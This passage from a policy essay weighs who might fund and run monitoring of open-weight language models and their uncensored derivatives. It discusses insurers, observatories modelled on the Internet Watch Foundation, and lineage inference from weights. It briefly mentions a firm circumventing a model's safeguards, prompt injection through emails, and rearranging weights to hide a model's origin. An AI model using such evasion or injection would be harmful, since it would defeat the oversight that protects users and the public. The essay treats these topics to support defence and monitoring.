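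Heron's developer is a more promising customer because it can be identified and has some assets. But it needs cover only if a court might hold it responsible. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), a response to a draft report on AI policy in California, argues that insurance probably won't work without liability. If the developer is not liable for what a stranger did with the model, its insurer has no claims to prevent and no reason to track derivatives.

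Insurers also worry about many customers claiming at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times, according to AI Central, that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. The greater danger is a fault in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims together. Open models could be especially risky because so many of them are derived from Qwen. But a company running its own copy can keep the old version if a new one turns out to be faulty, so a bad update won't necessarily reach everyone on the same day.

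This danger is one of the better reasons for an insurer to pay a monitor. To limit how much it could lose from one fault, an insurer has to know how many of its customers depend on the same base model, including those who don't know where their model came from. It could learn this through lineage inference.

An insurer could also limit the loss by attaching ISO's standard exclusion to a policy, which costs almost nothing compared with a subscription at $300,000 a year. Even Trout expects that insurers who learn about catastrophic AI risks will "simply write new exclusions". Specialist insurers can win business by covering what others exclude, but they will mainly cover losses that their customers fear.

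### Compulsory cover and state backing

A law could require developers to carry insurance and forbid insurers from excluding the worst risks. The case for requiring insurance is strongest for companies that could not pay for the harm they might do. A developer with $5 million in assets loses at most $5 million in a disaster, whether the damage comes to $10 million or $10 billion. With insurance, it pays towards the full damage in advance through its premiums. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that such a requirement can reduce harm.

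Trout thinks a broad insurance requirement with coverage limits of around $100 million would achieve little, because insurers would compete on price, wait for claims and exclude catastrophes if they could, while the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries. He would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and bar them from using their own subsidiaries to provide it.

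Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that cover of a few hundred million dollars would cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and that the market would fail much above $500 million. Developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, or the government could force insurers to share the risk through a joint pool. Either body would cover a few very large risks, so it would have a strong reason to study each one closely.

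These prices would be too high for many developers of open models. Cover of $200 million at 6% costs $12 million a year, four times the revenue of Heron's developer. Trout suggests that smaller developers' cover could depend on how active they are, but for an open model that might mean counting downloads, which would cause the same disputes as a levy. Exempting small developers would be simpler, but the mutual would then have no financial interest in Heron or anything made from it.

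An essay in Noema argues that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. It proposes punitive damages, an extra penalty courts could impose, to give companies a reason to avoid such risks.

Governments have dealt with extreme losses by promising to cover part of them. In 1957 the US Price-Anderson Act required nuclear operators to carry insurance and provided government backing for losses above it. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects power stations and charges more for those it finds less safe. A 1981 study inferred from its premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of operating a reactor, while the government estimated once in 20,000. The insurers' figure later proved closer to the truth. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers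 $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism until the government agreed to share future losses.

State backing can also encourage carelessness. Trout notes that both American programmes charged essentially flat rates for the government's share, so safer policyholders got no discount. A scheme for AI could do better by backing only insurers that pay for continuous monitoring and share their claims data. Nuclear insurance would still have one advantage, because an inspector who finds a fault can return to the same power station and check the repair. An insurer that found a fault in Heron could charge more to cover the developer's next model, but it could not make other people repair the copies they already had.

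## The case for philanthropic and academic observatories

An insurer has little reason to test Nightjar, because the people who receive Nightjar's scam letters are not the insurer's customers. A charity could pay for the test simply because the letters do harm. The best kind of charity for this is an observatory, a non-profit or academic project that collects and publishes data on a field over time.

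An observatory sells no models, so it loses no sales when it reports that a popular derivative will help with fraud. It doesn't have to follow a government's priorities either. CAISI's evaluations of open-weight models have all concerned Chinese ones, but an observatory could choose models by how many people use them and test Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss by the same rules. It could cover a model as small as Heron. It could also publish its results, so a bank preparing for Nightjar could read them.

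Researchers already produce some of this evidence, but often only once. The two counts of uncensored models on Hugging Face, for example, are too different to compare. An observatory could run the same search every month.

### What existing projects track

Epoch AI began by collecting data on AI models and now also tracks hardware and supercomputers, according to *What is Epoch*. It offers the data as both a free public service and a paid one. For open models, its most useful product is its estimate of how far they trail closed ones. Epoch AI (2026) reports that it published over a hundred outputs in 2025 and raised more than $10 million. In 2022, Epoch had only 13 staff, equal to nine full-time posts, and a single grant of $1.96 million.

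The ATOM project, run by Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand at Interconnects AI, tracks daily model downloads and compares each model's downloads with the norm for its size and age. Gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the normal number. A watcher could use this ratio to decide which models to retest. Raw download counts would mostly lead it to small models, since those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads.

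The Data Provenance Initiative, a collective of volunteer researchers, helped compile Hugging Face's download history and keeps a live dashboard. In some charts, Longpre and colleagues credit a derivative's downloads to its base model, so Nightjar's downloads would count towards Heron's if anyone had linked the two. Other charts exclude downloads of models more than a year old, to screen out automated downloads. This filter would be a mistake in safety monitoring, since criminals still use old image generators.

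In the same data, two of the ten most downloaded models with pages created in the year to August 2025 were copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022 that somebody had presumably uploaded again. Together, the copies had 3.5% of that year's downloads. An inventory can reveal such copies, which anyone watching only the original page would miss.

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm, mostly from news stories and public submissions, and groups those about the same event. An entry names the system's alleged developer and user if they are known, but both would be unknown for the bank's scam letters.

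| Project | Money and people | Updates | Monitoring tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About $50 million in listed donations since 2022 | Frequent analyses | Testing the capabilities of leading models |
| ATOM project | Two authors | Daily download counts | Inventory, and tracing through uploaders' tags |
| Data Provenance Initiative | Volunteers, with four Hugging Face employees among the paper's nine authors | Live dashboard | Inventory, and tracing of popular models |
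| AI Incident Database | A non-profit with outside contributors | As reports arrive | Collecting reports of misuse |

Together, these projects could show that Nightjar exists, how many people have downloaded it and perhaps that somebody has complained about it. But counting downloads, comparing capabilities and filing news reports does not establish whether a model still refuses harmful requests. None of the four projects seems to retest derivatives' safeguards regularly. A new observatory would have to add this testing and a way to warn people privately.

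### How companies fund the Internet Watch Foundation

A charity can get its funding from companies instead of philanthropists. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse online and works to get them removed, gets most of its income from technology companies.

The public can report images to the IWF's hotline, and IWF analysts also search for them. An analyst decides whether each image is illegal under British law. If it is, the IWF adds the image's digital fingerprint, or hash, to a list that its members use to block copies, and asks the company hosting the image to take it down. The *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025* counts 451,210 reports assessed that year, of which 311,610 contained or led to abuse material. In 2024, 63% of the reports came from the analysts' own searches. Hugging Face, by contrast, depends heavily on its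 users to report problems with models.

According to the IWF's *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts*, its income in the year to March 2025 was £7.05 million. Its 210 members paid £4.86 million of that (69%) in subscriptions, an average of about £23,000 each. Nominet, which runs the .uk domain registry, gave £795,000 in grants, and the Home Office, the British interior ministry, gave £526,000. The IWF had 75 staff.

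The Internet Watch Foundation's hash list helps its paying members keep illegal images off their services, and the UK's Online Safety Act now requires them to deal with such material. The law can't be the only reason they pay, though, because the foundation's income was already rising before those duties took effect in 2025.

Eleven trustees govern the IWF. Seven, including the chair, are independent, and the board recruits them through open competition. Three represent industry and are elected by a Funding Council, which is nominated by the IWF's members. The last is co-opted. Companies therefore can't outvote the independent trustees, but they have some influence over who those trustees are, because an industry trustee sits on the committees that choose them.

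The IWF has criticised its funders, calling on the government to be more ambitious and complaining that some companies launched AI tools without adequate safeguards. This is only modest evidence of independence, because a general complaint about companies is less risky for a charity than a damaging report on a large member.

### The IWF's legal standing

In England and Wales, deliberately downloading an image of child sexual abuse is a crime. It is a defence to prove that doing so was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Memorandum of Understanding*, a November 2022 agreement between prosecutors and police chiefs, explains when they will accept that defence. It recognises the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) as the body that notifies hosts of illegal images, and it treats a report to the IWF as a report to the authorities. The IWF may keep images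 for up to two years for purposes such as training. Anyone who does this work without a legitimate duty risks prosecution.

The IWF also has access to a government database of abuse images. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, says the IWF is the only organisation outside law enforcement with this access. The two signed an agreement in November 2025 on how the IWF can help Ofcom with its duties.

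The IWF may soon be able to test AI models too. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29, 2026, makes it an offence to possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce child abuse images. Because an honest tester could break that law, ministers may permit chosen organisations to hold such models, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions the IWF as the kind of charity ministers could choose. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026, when the official text, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, still marked it as "prospective".

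The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that companies have no legal duty to test their models before release or share the results. The lack of a duty matters less for open models, since an authorised tester could download and test them.

### What the IWF has found out about open image models

The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source models as the "tool of choice" for offenders making AI abuse images. These models run offline and have no moderation. Some offenders' forums ban members who use cloud services, because a company might identify them. In December 2025, analysts found 202 models on one dark-web forum, including some trained to imitate known victims.

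Hugging Face download counts would not have revealed that forum's collection. The analysts could find it because they know where offenders meet and are allowed to look at what is shared there. They also recognise some AI images as fake only because they know the real victims and that the scene never happened. The IWF still thinks it sees only part of the problem, since people also share models over encrypted networks and keep them on their own computers.

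The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the total depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, but changes in searching could hardly explain the whole rise. The paper also notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

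### What would carry over to language models

A similar charity for language models could sell hubs, cloud companies and banks subscriptions to a list of dangerous derivative models. Its hotline could take reports from both the police and the bank that had come across Nightjar. A board with an independent majority would be easy to copy, and so would a written agreement with the police. With that agreement, an observatory's staff would know in advance what they could keep and whom to tell if their tests produced, say, instructions for making a poison.

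The list would be harder to replicate for models. Services can match images with perceptual hashes, which stay similar when a picture is resized or slightly altered. An ordinary hash of Nightjar's file would change completely if somebody compressed the model, and thousands of the uncensored models on Hugging Face are compressed copies. The charity would have to find such copies through lineage inference, which does not yet work across a whole hub.

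IWF analysts also apply a legal definition that members have to accept anyway. A language model that answers every question is generally legal, so the charity would have to decide for itself which models to list. Hugging Face tolerates uncensored models and might object to a blocklist that includes thousands of them. A narrower list would probably keep more members. It could include models that their makers advertise for crime and models that police have found criminals using. The charity could publish test results for the others without asking anyone to remove them.

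Companies would also have less reason to join. Few businesses want to be known for hosting images of child abuse, but many customers want uncensored language models. Subscriptions would probably raise less than the IWF's do, so philanthropists or a government would have to pay for more of the work.

### When grants run out

A funder can decline to renew a grant, and a monitor's records are much less useful with a year missing. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists general support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, of $6.9 million in April 2023, $4.1 million in April 2024, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. These sums are generous but would be hard to plan around. Smaller projects are at greater risk of losing funding. The foundation Sentinel Bio gave Epoch AI $80,000 in September 2024 and $85,000 a year later to track AI models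 used in biology. *Funders* lists no grant from Sentinel Bio for 2026, although it omits anything below $70,000.

The IWF's subscriptions have been steadier than its government grants. The Charity Commission's *Financial history INTERNET WATCH FOUNDATION* shows that government grants fell from £477,000 in the year to March 2022 to £370,000 two years later, while total income rose from £5.5 million to £6.95 million. The IWF aims to keep enough in reserve to run its hotline and essential support for 12 months, and in March 2025 it had slightly more than that. Some earmarked grants don't cover the full cost of the work, and in the year to March 2025 the IWF moved about £67,000 from its general funds to projects with earmarked funding.

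An endowment would give an observatory more security. If it spends a fraction *s* of its investments each year and needs an annual budget *B*, the endowment *E* has to be

E = B / s.

An endowment that pays out 4% a year must be 25 times the annual budget. Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI about $47.8 million since 2022. If it had put the same amount into an endowment, Epoch AI would get about $1.9 million a year, roughly the size of its first grant. Few donors would endow a whole monitoring programme on those terms. An endowment makes more sense for the inventory, which costs relatively little to run and would be harmed most by a gap. Ordinary grants could then pay for the tests.

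### Whether funders' opinions would matter

Coefficient Giving, which has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI, gave about 96% of the money on Epoch AI's list of donations. If an observatory with the same funder reported that a derivative of Qwen was dangerous, Alibaba could suggest that the observatory had found what its donor expected.

Epoch AI has rules to guard against this. It does not lobby or recommend policies, it commits to disclosing industry sponsorship, and it seeks full editorial independence over the work it publishes. It still has commercial ties, including paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies, so that it will have more money if AI becomes more important. An observatory of open models should probably avoid such investments, because shares in Nvidia would give it a stake in the company buying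 Hugging Face.

Funders' opinions are more likely to influence which subjects an observatory studies than the results it reports. A foundation worried about biological weapons pays Epoch AI to track biological models, while none of the listed donations is specifically for tracking fraud. An observatory funded this way might measure pandemic risk carefully and never test Nightjar's scam letters.

Having several funders would help, though less if they think alike. Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two of Epoch AI's donors besides Coefficient Giving, also support work on extreme risks from AI. A strict limit on each donor's share could greatly reduce funding. Epoch AI's listed donors other than Coefficient Giving gave about $2.2 million in total. If no donor could provide more than a third of the money, Coefficient Giving could have added only $1.1 million, leaving Epoch AI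 with $3.3 million in donations instead of $50 million.

Publishing the data and methods is a cheaper protection. Lambert and Brand began collecting their figures to argue for more investment in American open models, while Longpre and colleagues studied who holds power in the market. The two teams count downloads differently, but both found a sharp rise in the use of Chinese models. A critic who distrusts either team can check its work against the other's.

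### Data that a hub could withdraw

Both download projects depend on Hugging Face, which supplied their older figures. Lambert and Brand could not continue their daily count if the company stopped publishing totals. Longpre and colleagues' live dashboard also uses public figures, which are less precise than the internal ones, and it runs on Hugging Face's site. Nvidia will be able to change these arrangements if it completes its purchase of Hugging Face.

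Keeping copies protects only the data already collected. Lambert and Brand's daily records will survive whatever Hugging Face does next, and Longpre and colleagues have released their dataset up to August 2025. For later data, an observatory could ask for a written agreement specifying which records it would receive, how often, and how much notice the hub must give before stopping. Ideally, it would sign before the sale closes and make the agreement binding on a new owner. Hugging Face has little obligation to accept such terms, but Nvidia has promised to keep the hub open and could cite the agreement as evidence of that.

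An agreement might also restrict what the observatory could publish, so it should protect the right to report findings that embarrass the hub, with an exception for users' personal details. If the hub withdrew its private records, the observatory could still download and test public models.

### Getting anyone to respond

An observatory can report Nightjar to Hugging Face but can't make the company remove it. The IWF has a similar problem with foreign hosts. Of the 291,273 reports it confirmed in 2024, only 987 concerned material hosted in the UK. For the rest, it relied on partner hotlines, foreign police and the hosting companies.

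The IWF has still had some success in changing the law. It published its first report on AI abuse images in October 2023. In February 2025 the government announced measures against image generators built to make them, and a minister publicly credited the IWF and another charity, the NSPCC, with campaigning for the change. Parliament passed the measures in April 2026, two and a half years after the first report. New models come out far more often than that, so an observatory that hoped to influence legislation would also need a quicker way to warn hubs and hosts.

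A regulator can act faster once a law exists. Ofcom began enforcement action on file-sharing services as soon as platforms' new duties took effect, working with the IWF, the police and others to identify the services most likely to host abuse images. Some services began using software that detects known images, and others blocked British users. There seems to be no comparable law against a model that answers every question, so a regulator that received an observatory's report on Nightjar might have nothing to enforce.

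## How much a watcher could see, and what it could change

A report on Nightjar is worth paying for only if the watcher can find models like it and somebody acts on the report. Sceptics doubt both. The public record of open models has large gaps, and much of what people do with a downloaded model never appears in it.

### Labels and watermarks

Nightjar's uploader left the base-model field blank, which is normal. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that over 60% of models on Hugging Face document no parent. Hugging Face does not check the tags that people do fill in. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong tag can be an honest mistake, for example when someone re-uploads another person's model. Only 7.1% of models on the site declare their training datasets, according to *Don't Trust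 the Label* (2026).

The watcher could test Nightjar without knowing where it came from, but knowing its base model would save work, because weaknesses often pass from a base model to its derivatives. Ogawa and colleagues cite research in which attack prompts designed for a base model worked better on its derivatives than prompts designed for unrelated models did. If a watcher found such a weakness in Heron and knew which models were its 141 derivatives, it could warn their users before testing each one.

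A developer can also watermark its model. Some watermarks slightly change how the model picks words as it writes, and a user can switch those off. Others are part of the weights, such as a faint pattern in the numbers or the secret question that Heron's developer could have built in. These last longer, but they don't always survive fine-tuning or compression. Casper and colleagues add that no standard test measures how well a watermark survives several changes in a row, such as quantization followed by fine-tuning. Watermarks also don't help with the many models already in circulation.

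The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares tracing methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, because both are useful even though people can evade them with some effort. The institute thinks the main obstacle is getting hubs to build them in.

### Reading a model's ancestry from its weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative's numbers stay close to its parent's. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, uses this to infer lineage. It reads weights from the same positions in two models and treats each sample as a long list of numbers, *a* and *b*. It then calculates their cosine similarity,

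similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

which is 1 when the two lists are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A compressed copy of the model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this score with three other comparisons. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection.

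Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 derivatives whose parents were documented by the organisations that made them. It picked the right parent out of eight every time and made no false matches in 107 wrong pairings. This is encouraging, but the test is small, and the tool's makers ran and published it themselves. Even with no false matches in 107 pairings, the true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3%.

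Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its weights so that they no longer line up with its parent's, while the model still gives the same answers. One of modelDNA's four comparisons should survive this, but its makers acknowledge that published attacks have beaten methods that researchers thought were robust. Ordinary engineering can also cause the tool to miss a match. It found none for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48.

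If a company offers a model only through its own servers, a watcher can't read the weights at all. Ogawa and colleagues have a method for such cases, which needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to given pieces of text. Fine-tuning a model on a text makes the model rate that text as more probable, and later derivatives inherit the increase. For a possible parent *f*, a model *m* and a set of *n* example texts from one training task, the method calculates

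δ = (1/n) × Σ (Sₘ − S_f),

where S is the average log-probability per token that each model gives a text. If δ is large for one task and close to zero for the rest, *m* is probably *f*'s child. Unlike cosine similarity, the result also shows which of the two came first.

Ogawa and colleagues tried this on 25 small family trees they had built, most of them with seven models. With the actual training examples, the method found the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing in a seven-model tree. But it assumes the investigator has every model in the family and knows every task used in training. A company checking a contractor's work might meet both conditions, but someone who came across Nightjar would meet neither.

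### Why the comparisons multiply

Hugging Face had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and modelDNA's reference list contains 37 base models. Comparing everything on the site with everything on the list takes

2,900,000 × 37 ≈ 107 million comparisons.

Each base model added to the list means another 2.9 million comparisons, and if the uploads and the list both double, the number of comparisons quadruples. False matches increase with the number of comparisons, and even a rate of one in a thousand would leave the watcher about 107,000 to sort out. The real number should be lower, because the tool can immediately rule out many pairs in which the two models have different shapes.

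The slowest part is reading the models. At two minutes each, 2.9 million models would take one machine 11 years, or 100 machines about 40 days. The estimate is rough because many models are smaller than 7 billion parameters and the tool can't read some file formats. After that, if a hub received 2,000 new models a day, reading them would take about 67 hours of machine time, which three machines could provide. Casper and colleagues judged that tracing lineage across a whole hub was not practical with the methods they reviewed, but these figures suggest that checking uploads against a short list of base models may now be practical.

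Building a complete family tree is much harder, because Nightjar's immediate parent might be another derivative of Heron. The watcher would have to compare every model with every other one. For *n* models that means n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 4.2 trillion for Hugging Face, which would take 133 years at a thousand a second. Sorting the models by base first would cut this considerably, but the comparisons within each group would still grow with the square of its size.

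### Merged and distilled models

A merged model has two or more parents. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights, so if *y* is a sample from the merged model and *x₁*, *x₂* and so on are samples from its parents, then

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, with the α's adding up to 1.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can estimate each parent's share of a merged model. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, the investigator has to supply a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left another model's true parent off the list, the tool assigned a 0.44 share to one of that model's grandparents. If someone merged Nightjar with an unpublished model of their own, the investigator could not supply a complete list.

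Distillation, in which a developer trains a second model to imitate the first one's answers, leaves even less to find because the two need not share any weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a weight comparison that perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from unrelated models in their tests, but it grouped distilled models with the unrelated ones. That grouping is correct for detecting copied weights, but a safety monitor also needs to know whether a new model has learned Nightjar's habit of answering everything.

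To find distilled models, a watcher has to compare how models behave. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a method that can compare models even if they share no weights, by running each one on 250 inputs and measuring how similar the results are. The method is meant to suggest pairs for closer study. It requires running every model, which takes more computing than reading part of a file.

### How quickly use restrictions disappear

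If Heron's licence forbids fraud, that clause could help a watcher, because it gives a hub or a hosting company a stated rule to apply. It won't stop a criminal, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a family of open models, gives that as one reason for leaving such restrictions out. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 17.8% of the models it studied had custom licences with rules on use.

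Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, studied whether licence restrictions on use survive when people make derivatives of a model. They collected the records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and used tags, descriptions and repository names to identify about a million links between models and their derivatives. A program then searched each licence for restrictions on use. When they checked the program against 200 licences that a person and a language model had classified, 96% of the restrictions it reported were real, and it found 91% of those present.

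The team started with 1,916 original models that had restrictions and followed their 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of derivation. The share with a visible restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. If *h* is the number of steps, the share is roughly

2^(−h/1.31),

or 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also found that 38% of models one step from the original had a public record complete enough to tell whether any restriction applied. The share was 9% at seven steps, although it rose above half at some steps in between. They found no such collapse in PyPI, the main library of Python software, where licence terms became looser over the first two steps and then levelled off. Software packages list the packages they depend on in a form that machines can read, whereas someone who fine-tunes Heron has to copy its restrictions by hand.

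These results cover the wording of licences, not how the models behave or whether a court would still enforce a restriction that nobody had repeated. The study also relies on documented links between models, so a model like Nightjar would not appear among Heron's descendants.

A hub could reduce the amount of missing information. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, having models automatically inherit their parents' terms helped only when the hub applied the rule to more than half of the models with missing licences. Requiring every model to declare a licence, with restrictive terms as the default, worked better. When the hub enforced this for three-quarters of the models with missing licences, at least 80% of descendants became impossible to check after an average of about 20 steps, rather than seven.

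### Banned image models that stayed available

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, followed models from one hub to another to find image generators that their makers advertise for harmful uses. They defined "harmful" as anything that at least one of seven hubs prohibits or restricts, and turned the list of these things into 99 search terms. They searched eight hubs and used GPT-5 to read each model's description. By May 2026 they had found 23,947 models. Two experts checked a sample of 500 and found that about 12% of the harmful labels that GPT-5 had assigned were wrong.

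The total is a poor measure of danger because the definition is so broad. About 76% of the models make sexual or nude images, many of them legal in most countries, and 38% copy characters or other protected material. Only 1,105 are advertised for sexual content involving minors, and 935 imitate real people. The search would also miss any model with an innocent description. Wang and colleagues count copies and versions separately, so the total overstates the number of distinct models.

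The study's evidence on copying is more useful to a monitor. CivArchive, a site that collects links to models on other hubs, listed 8,318 of the study's models, all of them mirrors of models from elsewhere. Of these, 997 (12%) were still available through CivArchive after they were removed from Civitai. The paper's summary gives 12% as the share of all the models in the study, but the correct figure is about 4%.

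Civitai tightened its rules on April 23, 2025. The next day, CivArchive added a large batch of Civitai's models, which made up most of the models it added that month. The tighter rules did not seem to discourage makers of such models, who uploaded 451 new ones to Civitai in April and 446 in May.

CivArchive relies on other sites to store the files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to 942 repositories on Hugging Face, which belonged to only 424 accounts. Most of the repositories had no description, so a user would have little reason to report them. Two held the same 9,982 files. Hugging Face may allow some of this material, but it could find exact copies of anything it bans by comparing digital fingerprints, without inferring lineage. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share these fingerprints with one another. Copies may survive partly because nobody has the job of looking for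 them across sites.

### What each candidate could see

Someone who downloads Heron, fine-tunes it at home and never uploads the result leaves no public trace beyond the original download. Even a much better tracing method would not help, because there is no uploaded file to compare with the original. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, spent a week getting round the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6. Moonshot could have learned of this only because Mindgard told it.

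Each candidate would have a different view of the remaining activity:

| Activity | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Public uploads and their copies on other hubs | Any of the five, including an observatory with no special access |
| Deleted models, uploaders' accounts and full download records | The hub operator |
| Requests to a copy on a company's servers | The company running it, which is sometimes the developer |
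| Models that businesses use | Their insurers, through applications and claims |
| Models shared on criminal forums | Police, or an authorised charity such as the Internet Watch Foundation |
| Secret intelligence about attacks | A government institute, if its partner agencies share it |
| Private copies and private fine-tuning | Nobody, until police seize a device or someone reports harm |

An observatory could therefore do much of the inventory and testing, but it would need information from others to learn what people did with the models. The last row may matter most for serious crime, and nobody knows how much activity it covers.

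### The case against paying for a watcher

Sceptics can accept all of this and still object that the watcher would change very little. Nobody can recall Nightjar's weights once people have copied them. If Hugging Face delists the model, an archive may already list a mirror. Learning that Nightjar exists might not be useful either. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. If he is nearly right, a bank could assume that a version like Nightjar exists as soon as Heron comes out, without paying anyone to find it.

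The same money might do more good elsewhere. The best guess of researchers at the UK AI Security Institute is that careful selection of training data and thorough audits before release are among the most important measures for open models. The institute and academic partners found that removing harmful material from a model's training data could be more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added afterwards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also concentrates on safeguards before release, partly because monitoring open models afterwards is so difficult, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). A bank could instead spend the money on payment checks, which its insurer would probably prefer.

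This is a good argument for spending on safer training, but it has limits too. Casper and colleagues report that one filtering method used less than 1% of the computing needed for training but threw out many harmless documents. Filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, and it may not suit computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. It also helps only with future models, and only if their developers choose to use it. Heron is already public, and filtering the data for its successor would do nothing about Nightjar.

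Another objection is that outsiders already examine open models without an official watcher. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that open models make it easier to find and fix flaws. Volunteers have exposed several doubtful claims about where models came from. In 2025, for example, an anonymous group published evidence that Huawei had derived one of its Pangu models from Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied.

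The same examples show the limits of unpaid scrutiny. The group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and the dispute continued with no neutral party able to repeat the calculations. Bin Adil and Aamir say such investigations depend on whether someone with the right skills happens to have a free weekend. Moonshot had not replied to Mindgard when CBS News published its report. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, thinks openness is at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

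Some people also fear that official monitoring would discourage developers from releasing models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that government restrictions on open models threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security. Its article does not discuss monitoring, but a small developer might reasonably worry that monitoring would lead to restrictions. A false accusation could also do damage, so modelDNA reports only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent" with a particular parent.

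There is little evidence on how many uploaders a watcher would discourage. Civitai's experience suggests that even stricter rules may not discourage many, although it covers only one month and people who had already chosen to make controversial models. A watcher that only reads public pages and tests public files should discourage even fewer. The risk would grow if its reports regularly led to bans. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing off access to open models moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. A watcher whose warnings drove uploaders off the public hubs would lose sight of them.

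### What a warning could change

A warning can be useful even if Nightjar never disappears. The UK AI Security Institute notes that stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread. Suppose that people download Nightjar 1,000 times a week, and that a watcher's report leads Hugging Face to remove it 18 weeks sooner than it otherwise would. If a share *m* of the people who would have downloaded it in that time find a copy elsewhere, the number who don't get it is

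1,000 × 18 × (1 − m).

If half of them find a copy, the other 9,000 do not. Those 9,000 are probably the least determined users, so harm would fall less than downloads. But many people who run scams are not experts, and some may well give up if the first link fails.

Defenders also gain time. UK AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber skills. Defenders can use that to judge roughly when to prepare, but not to tell which model criminals will choose. If the watcher reported that Nightjar's downloads had jumped, the bank could generate scam letters with it and test its filters on them. This partly answers Garraghan's point. Without the watcher, the bank could have guessed that an uncensored Heron existed, but it would not have known which version was spreading or what it did well.

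A warning is more likely to change what businesses do than what criminals do. If a travel company learns that hidden instructions in emails can hijack its version of Heron, it can switch to another model or add a filter. The company may be using a derivative whose description doesn't mention Heron, so the watcher needs to trace which models were built from it. Companies that sell access to models can also remove them, which cuts off people who don't have the equipment to run the models themselves. Wang and colleagues found that one such provider, Runware, offered 3,928 of the image models in their study.

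Developers can use what a watcher learns in their next release. The UK AI Security Institute suggests replacing a harmful model with a safer version so that the old one goes out of use sooner. This should work well with ordinary users, who tend to want the newest model, but it will work less well with offenders who still prefer old image generators because those models lack safeguards.

The case for issuing warnings is strongest when the watcher can reach people who want to avoid harm, and weak when the user is a skilled criminal with a private copy of the model. A watcher that spent most of its budget on getting models taken down would be funding the activity with the least evidence that it works.

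### How to test whether monitoring reduces harm

Wang and colleagues measured whether models stayed available, and Xu and colleagues measured whether restrictions stayed visible. Neither team set out to measure whether harm fell. Comparing reported harm before and after a watcher started work would not reliably show whether the watcher reduced it either. A good watcher would make misuse easier to report, so reports could rise even while harm fell.

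A randomised trial would be better. A watcher could recruit several dozen banks and send half of them, chosen at random, a monthly warning with sample scam letters from models that were spreading quickly. The other half would get the same service a year later. The outcome to compare is the share of attempted scams that succeed. To detect a fall from *p₁* to *p₂*, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

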